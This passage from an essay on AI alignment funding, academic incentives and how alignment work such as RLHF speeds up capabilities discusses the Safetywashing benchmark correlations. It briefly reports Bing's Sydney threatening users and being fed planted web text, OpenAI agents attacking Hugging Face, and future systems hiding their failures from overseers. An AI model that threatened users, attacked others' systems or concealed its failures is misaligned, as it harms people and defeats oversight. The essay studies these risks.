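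A professor who takes on a doctoral student needs several years of funding, so continuity matters as much as the size of a grant. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for another funding round would open that summer. In a later notice, *The Alignment Project*, the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

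The project is also small compared with private funding. Its roughly $35 million is less than 2% of the safety grants Manifund listed for 2026. Coefficient Giving has approved more than four times as much for Resolution, the new alignment organisation. Resolution's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously held the same position at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the growth in alignment funding has come from donors who can fund work outside universities.

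Senior support is the strongest of the five signs. In 2020 Leech listed ten influential AI researchers who backed alignment work, but noted that their support was often only verbal. The Alignment Project's advisory board now includes Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Bengio and Goldwasser have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

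Some senior academics are doing alignment research themselves. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT have a grant to apply the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what happens when designers can make an AI forget things, which they can't do with people. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in arithmetic geometry, is a professor at Toronto and a researcher on OpenAI's safety team.

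Such people make the field more respectable, and other academics may follow them. But they come from economics and pure mathematics and probably would not have worked on improving language models otherwise, so they add to alignment work without displacing much of the capabilities work that Leech hoped to replace.

### Do academic incentives favour easy problems?

Leech's case for academia rests on things his model left out, such as the experienced supervisors and government money already mentioned. A typical professor also teaches hundreds of students and has chances to influence policy. Leech also cited an analysis suggesting that university researchers had produced perhaps 80% of the insights behind AI's capabilities at the time, so he saw no reason to assume they would fail at alignment once they took it up.

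Experienced supervisors are less useful if they don't understand the problem, and the critic of Leech's estimate thought that most academics supervising safety research had little useful to say about long-term alignment. Leech recognised that the whole dispute might depend on how much general skill in AI research carries over to alignment. He had assumed that a fair amount does.

*The role of academia in AI safety* argues that publishing forces researchers to produce concrete solutions to concrete problems. A commenter took this further and proposed that the alignment community define problems clearly and academics solve them. The commenter based the proposal on ImageNet, a large public test of image recognition that led to rapid progress when researchers competed on it.

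Others doubted that anyone can define the problems yet, because the hardest step may be finding a simplified problem that keeps the difficult part. Researchers who need to publish may then choose whatever they can finish with current systems. One critic thought that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needs a solution in ten. The post's author accepted that researchers would sometimes put publishing ahead of the real goal, but thought that was better than having no way to measure progress.

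Academia's record is hard to judge because people disagree about what counts as success. Sceptics of academia pointed to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model, and said that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made most of the progress. A defender replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. But these methods explain predictions after the fact, and one critic of explainability research thought such work nearly useless for understanding how models function.

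John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that the whole field has drifted towards easy problems. He compares researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, Alice, a new researcher, spends a few months on how to extract a model's knowledge, correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to another topic. Bob works on an easier problem, gets results and keeps his funding. After many such cases, most of the researchers who remain are like Bob, even if nobody intended that.

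Wentworth thinks people also avoid hard problems instinctively. They notice the real difficulty, don't know where to start, and turn back to something easier, then find a reason why the easier work is useful. He suspects a similar process at companies, where a chief executive who wants to build AGI first will prefer whichever safety theory allows it.

He blames recruitment through university student clubs, which attract capable but fairly typical science undergraduates. He would rather recruit people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD, and have them form a mostly separate community.

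This criticism applies as much to private funders, training programmes and companies as to universities. But Wentworth is harsher about public money. In another discussion, he said he would prefer no funding to government funding, because politicians can't judge the research and would defer to whoever seemed expert. He expected that as the field filled with poor work, its typical members would decide what counted as success, and good researchers would have trouble finding each other. He also expected public funding to speed up capabilities research.

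Suppose 100 people work on alignment, 50 of them do useful research, and the field trains 20 newcomers a year with randomly chosen supervisors. On average, ten newcomers learn from a useful researcher. Public money then expands the field to 1,000 people, only 100 of them useful, and the number of newcomers rises to 200, of whom 20 learn from a useful researcher. The share of useful researchers has fallen from half to a tenth, but twice as many people are doing useful research and twice as many are learning it. The expansion would be harmful only if the other 900 got in the way of the 100, perhaps by winning the grants or misleading the people who make decisions.

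Wentworth compared alignment with psychology, where he thinks weak studies flourished because typical psychologists didn't know enough statistics to recognise them. He said that even wasteful spending on cancer produces some progress, because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no equally clear test, and benchmarks don't provide one if their scores mostly track general capabilities.

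One opponent argued that secure jobs matter most. France has unusually many permanent, publicly funded research posts, and had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. Another participant objected that anyone with the training can check a proof, while an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real systems. This difference makes France's success in mathematics a poor guide to alignment. Machine learning is a closer comparison, since it is a huge field with a lot of public funding and has still made rapid progress, but like mathematics it has clear tests of success.

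The Alignment Project, a government programme, is early evidence against the most pessimistic view of public funding. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, and much of the money went to theory. Wentworth wanted to attract physicists, and one grant supports the physicist Eva Silverstein and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli, who are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict. He also praised the ILIAD conference series as a place where people were making progress on the hard problems, and its organisers are now helping to launch the alignment journal. Neither the grants nor the journal has existed long enough to show whether the research is any good.

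Even if academics favour easier problems, those may be the right ones, as Wentworth admits is possible in principle. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes researchers who have become much more optimistic because companies can test each model, find its failures and correct them in the next one. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, still fear there won't be enough time to learn from mistakes before AGI.

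Those changes of mind came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack showed that methods in use at a leading company had failed seriously. People could also discover and study the failure, so an optimist can count it as part of the process of correction. We can learn less from it about whether the same process would work on a system that can hide its failures. Wentworth worries most about that case, and academics will find it the hardest to turn into a paper.

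## Does alignment research itself advance capabilities?

Alignment researchers can advance capabilities without meaning to. If an alignment result also makes models more useful or cheaper to train, companies will use it for that. This is a problem for Leech's idea, because someone who moves from capabilities work to alignment may still add to C.

Let L be the capabilities progress that comes from a year of the recruit's alignment work, as a fraction of what a year of ordinary capabilities work produces. For each year in the new job, a recruit then removes on average

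d(1 − q) − L

years of capabilities work. As before, *d* is the chance that the recruit would otherwise have worked on capabilities, and *q* is the chance that an employer refills the vacancy. If *d* is a half and *q* is four fifths, the first term is 0.1. C then grows whenever the recruit's alignment work leaks more than a tenth as much progress as ordinary capabilities work produces.

R would still usually fall. With 1,000 people in alignment and 50,000 in capabilities, an alignment recruit with an L of 1 lowers R by about 0.098%, compared with 0.1% for a recruit with no leakage. Moderate leakage can therefore make it false that alignment work replaces capabilities work, while hardly weakening the case for doing alignment work.

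L can also be far above 1 if one method changes what the whole industry can sell. Dual use is a matter of degree, so critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can accept that it is an alignment method. They object that it helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product but little with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

### Learning from human feedback

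A language model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with a list of similar questions. RLHF usually corrects this in three steps. First, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

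1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Without one, it can find answers that the reward model scores highly and people dislike.

The procedure is the same whether the people comparing answers care about honesty or working code, so improving it helps with both.

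Training a model this way can make it much more useful. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, a version of GPT-3 trained with this method, to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, uses this result to argue that RLHF mattered a great deal commercially. His essay, *What just happened?* (2026), is a history of how alignment researchers advanced capabilities.

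The comparison may show less than Ngo thinks. He describes the larger model as one that had already had supervised fine-tuning, but in the sentence he quotes, OpenAI calls it only GPT-3. InstructGPT learned from both example answers and human comparisons. If the larger model had learned from neither, the result measures the effect of the whole procedure, not how much the comparisons add to imitation. OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT to please labellers, which probably raised its score in a test that labellers judged. Ngo accepted in the comments that this could bring the hundredfold difference in size "a long way down".

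### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended that work soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by his reasons for the work but rejects any general assumption that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. His argument that other techniques worked nearly as well led to a long dispute.

In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he wrote that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He had seen head-to-head comparisons of OpenAI models with supervised tuning and with RLHF, and the difference was real but modest. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. He also thought ChatGPT made such an impression because the public had badly underestimated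 language models, and that people would have discovered this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In his view, it gave OpenAI fine control over what the model would say, and controversial statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He also pointed out that the only other company focused on capabilities to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined.

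Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, seemed to offer a test a few weeks later. It insulted and threatened users, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF had made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. But that conclusion depends on the observer's guess. Users also planted text for Sydney to find through web search, which the first ChatGPT didn't have.

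Habryka's argument is stronger for public products, which have to cope with hostile users as well as ordinary ones. But it doesn't show how long companies would have needed to find a substitute.

The two also tried to work out how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, out of a world total he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano thought an increase of that size, 2–5%, might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Counting other effects, he thought OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected much of the new money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

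If AGI arrives a week sooner, a field of 600 alignment researchers loses about 12 person-years of work. ChatGPT therefore lost the field between 12 and 46 person-years on Christiano's estimate of the speedup, and between 92 and 185 on Habryka's. The loss is greater if the field is larger when AGI arrives. RLHF research might have helped alignment enough to make up for this loss, but not if it mostly solved problems that companies would soon have solved for themselves.

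Christiano had wanted to use RLHF as a basis for more ambitious methods, such as having models debate each other or split hard tasks into easier ones. He expected these methods to start working with fairly small models. He later conceded that he had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100, and so could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on ideas that worked at a smaller scale.

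### Does holding back only store up faster progress?

Christiano also defended RLHF with the overhang argument described earlier, and he applied the same reasoning to spending. He preferred that transformative AI come from training runs costing $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because companies that have already spent heavily have less room to speed up.

Ngo objects that people have used this argument to justify speeding up algorithmic progress, investment and public awareness of what models can do. Each time, they assumed something else would limit progress later. If safety researchers speed up every input in turn, nothing will be left to limit progress.

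A commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. According to the commenter, its proponents accepted that faster work now would bring AGI sooner, but claimed that progress would be slower at each level of capability, including the last stretch before AGI, because fewer chips would exist by then.

Suppose that last stretch needs a fixed amount of computing, which takes 12 months with the chips available in 2030. If it starts in 2032 instead, with four times as many chips, it takes three months. Starting in 2030 therefore brings AGI forward by 15 months. Researchers lose 24 ordinary months but gain nine months with nearly finished systems, so they benefit only if a month with those systems is worth more than about 2.7 ordinary months.

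The overhang argument is coherent, but it holds only if software advances without making chips arrive sooner. RLHF fits that condition poorly, because its largest effect was probably on investment. Ngo cites a figure that AI spending accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Even Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defended much of Christiano's record against Ngo, wrote that the overhang arguments seemed bad or half-baked in retrospect.

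### Ngo's history of three companies

Christiano thought the more serious charge against the safety community was that it had helped train language models at all, and this is a large part of Ngo's history.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to build larger language models partly because he thought alignment researchers needed them. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

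Other researchers at OpenAI built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. One justification was that a model would be more honest if it could look things up, and several people joined the project because they were interested in alignment. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

DeepMind paid relatively little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, arrived from OpenAI. In 2020, Irving helped start its first large language model, Gopher. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which the team presented as alignment research. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that he expected RLHF to fail, but that it turned out to be necessary for a real chatbot.

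Anthropic's first paper proposed training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ngo objects that no such general assistant existed yet, so the company was building a more capable system to have something to align.

The three cases weaken the excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway. Suppose three teams can each develop a method, and each expects the other two to do so within months. Each team is right that holding back alone would achieve little. But if all three are alignment researchers who talk to one another, they could agree to hold back until an outsider found the method. That delay would be far longer than the sum of the delays each team could cause alone.

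Ngo expects two current lines of alignment research to advance capabilities in the same way. Methods for supervising AI on tasks whose results people can't easily check will produce training data for more capable models. Systems that automate alignment research will also be good at automating capabilities research. He thinks that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented models that reason at length before answering.

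Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is confident that alignment researchers persuaded themselves of convenient conclusions, and that so much harmful work is now called alignment that promoting the whole field is no longer defensible. This directly challenges Leech, whose proposed academic field would have to be large. Ngo would instead support research that aims at deep scientific understanding. He praises early work on the inner workings of models and Owain Evans's studies of their surprising behaviour.

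### What Ngo's critics say

Marks agreed that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so he should change course if those choices made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. Many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will help companies sell AI. Evidence that alignment research sped up capabilities therefore doesn't show by itself that the research did more harm than good.

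Marks pointed out that current models could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't. They also write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor, and they help somewhat with tasks that have no automatic test, such as investigating how another AI behaved. He thought building AI from language models probably explained much of this.

He also defended RLHF as a scientific step. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate between models and it had worked, they couldn't have told whether the debate itself had helped or only the human judgements used along the way. Some of the work on RLHF also studied its dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic founders, praised a follow-up paper on summarising text because its researchers had realised that the method would break down if they optimised too hard, and had measured how badly it did.

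Ngo said the praise moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet. He also agreed with Marks that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. He doesn't think anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, so he judges people by how honestly they seem to reason.

That may be a sensible way to decide whom to trust, but it can't show whether the leakage outweighed the benefits. Ngo's history gives good evidence that leakage was large in a few famous projects, but much less evidence about what those projects did for alignment. It also relies partly on his memory. After a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had delayed an important paper on scaling by about six months, he withdrew his claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold it back.

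Another commenter argued that AI would have advanced without the safety community, since other organisations were already building larger models. The commenter estimated that the community had sped up AI by two to four years at most. The commenter meant this as a defence, but four years would be a large loss if alignment research involves steps that must be done one after another.

Famous projects also give a poor idea of typical leakage, though they may determine the average. If 999 of 1,000 alignment researchers leak nothing in a year, and the last one makes a discovery worth 200 years of ordinary capabilities work, then L for the whole field that year is 0.2, twice the amount needed to cancel the displacement in the earlier example.

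### Attempts to measure leakage

If a few projects cause most of the leakage, it would help to identify them in advance. One strict rule is that safety research should avoid "capabilities externalities", meaning side effects that bring AGI closer. Its supporters think researchers can follow it in more than a dozen areas and still do practical work. They want to improve safety relative to capabilities as models grow. Suppose a safety score rises by ten points whenever developers use ten times as much computing power. A method that added five points at every size, or raised the gain from ten points to twelve, would make models safer than growth alone would.

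To apply such a rule, people need to know which safety scores would rise anyway. *Safetywashing* tests this statistically, starting with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. It puts every test on the same scale, then uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. That combination captures 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value on it is its capabilities score.

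They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. They did the same with the computing power used in training, where they could find or estimate it. They rescaled every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computing power |
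|---|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Supervising AI on hard questions | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Supervising AI on long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Bias in ambiguous situations | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
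| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several safety benchmarks were therefore more closely correlated with capabilities than a typical pair of capabilities tests were with each other. A company could train a larger model, report higher scores on these benchmarks and call the result progress on safety. *Safetywashing* reports that Google DeepMind used one bias test as a safety measure, although its designers had included it only to check ordinary question answering.

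The results for scalable oversight also affect the earlier count of conference papers, which gave an R of 86 when only alignment training and scalable oversight counted as alignment. *Safetywashing* argues that many scalable oversight methods are general performance improvements under another name. If all 164 scalable oversight papers count as capabilities work, R rises to about 117.

But these correlations don't measure leakage, which is whether safety researchers' methods would make models more capable. A high correlation suggests that companies will raise the score anyway, so extra safety researchers who work on it may add little. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across different language models. Yet it can isolate calibration when someone tries several techniques on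 a single model.

A more direct test would apply a new alignment method to a fixed model and measure the change in both safety and general ability. This would detect a method that improves reasoning as a side effect. It would miss the kind of capability gains that Habryka and Christiano argued about, because ChatGPT's greatest effect on capabilities came through money and competition, which can't be measured by testing a model.

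The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed. The "alignment" benchmarks measure which answers people like, and most alignment researchers hope to achieve much more than that. *Safetywashing* acknowledges that these benchmarks don't capture the rare but critical failures those researchers worry about most.

### When safety research leads to deployment

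Safety research can also increase danger without making a model more capable, if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will release a model if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, which is far more risk than the public would accept. The model would have a 30% chance of causing one, so the company holds it back. Safety researchers then lower the chance to 8%, and the company releases the model, which raises the actual risk from zero to 8%.

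If alignment research cuts the risk from a system from 30% to 8% and the company then releases it, the effect of the research depends on whether the company would have released the system anyway. The research does more good than harm if the chance of release without it was above about 27% (8 divided by 30). Competition makes a high chance more plausible. Research that fixes only the faults people can see is worse, because the risk stays at 30% while the company believes it is 8%. That research doesn't reduce the danger, and it may lead the company to release the system.

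Companies do sometimes hold models back for such reasons. According to the Reuters report mentioned earlier, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that aligning the current model is always one of the main obstacles to selling it and paying for the next one. Outside researchers who help remove that obstacle may only be doing the company's work for it. Another commenter thought outside researchers should therefore focus on problems that customers and executives can't yet see.

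A third commenter accepted a weaker version of this argument, agreeing that researchers have less effect on problems that everyone can see. But a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it and still not make the world pause until someone solves it.

Other people regard commercial usefulness as an advantage. An alignment method does no good if developers ignore it, and they are much more likely to adopt one that also improves their product. Suppose a pure alignment method would do ten units of good if companies used it, but there is only a 10% chance that they will. Its expected benefit is one unit. A method that does four units of good and that every company adopts is better as long as its leakage does less than three units of harm. Before RLHF, researchers wondered how anyone could write human values into a program by hand, and companies now routinely train models on human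 judgements.

This is a good defence of methods that companies would otherwise neglect, but a weaker defence of RLHF if Christiano was right that someone else would have developed it.

### Do universities leak more than companies?

Academics normally publish, so any company can use their discoveries. This suggests that findings from a large academic field would spread more widely than those from alignment teams inside companies, though companies also published much of the work in Ngo's history, including the papers on InstructGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant. Researchers also took ideas with them when they changed jobs, as Irving did when he moved to DeepMind.

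Publication spreads the alignment benefits as well. If one company keeps a method for detecting deception secret, its rivals' models are no safer. Marks checks his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every developer to have a result. If so, he probably isn't doing the work just to help Anthropic win. But he has been publishing less, partly because some of his work makes models more valuable and colleagues may object to helping competitors.

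Company researchers also work much closer to the product. WebGPT's code could go straight into ChatGPT, while someone usually has to rebuild a university's prototype for a large model. People who join a company to work on alignment may fail to find a project that helps alignment far more than capabilities, and settle for one they can barely justify to their friends. Those with many ideas and little attachment to any of them are more likely to find a better project.

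Academics have more trouble keeping a dangerous discovery secret, because their careers depend on publishing. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague said that in early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models better agents, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group saw that these ideas would advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. The member said this restraint earned the group almost no credit and made it hard for some years to keep staff and raise money, though its funding grew in 2026.

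One reader of Ngo's essay suggested that researchers could publish a coded fingerprint of a dangerous idea and reveal the idea once others had found it. This resembles the arrangement that let physicists establish priority while delaying publication. Another reader had considered doing this but thought that showing an idea was good would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments.

Secrecy may not achieve much either. A commenter who had pressed the open research group EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting was later unsure whether this had made any difference.

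How much an academic alignment field advances capabilities probably depends more on what it studies than on how open it is. Theoretical work on what a judge can verify in a debate between two AIs gives companies little they can use soon, but if a doctoral student finds a cheaper way to train on human preferences, all of them can use it immediately. Ngo's worst cases happened inside companies, but his history covers only companies, so it can't show that universities would have done better.
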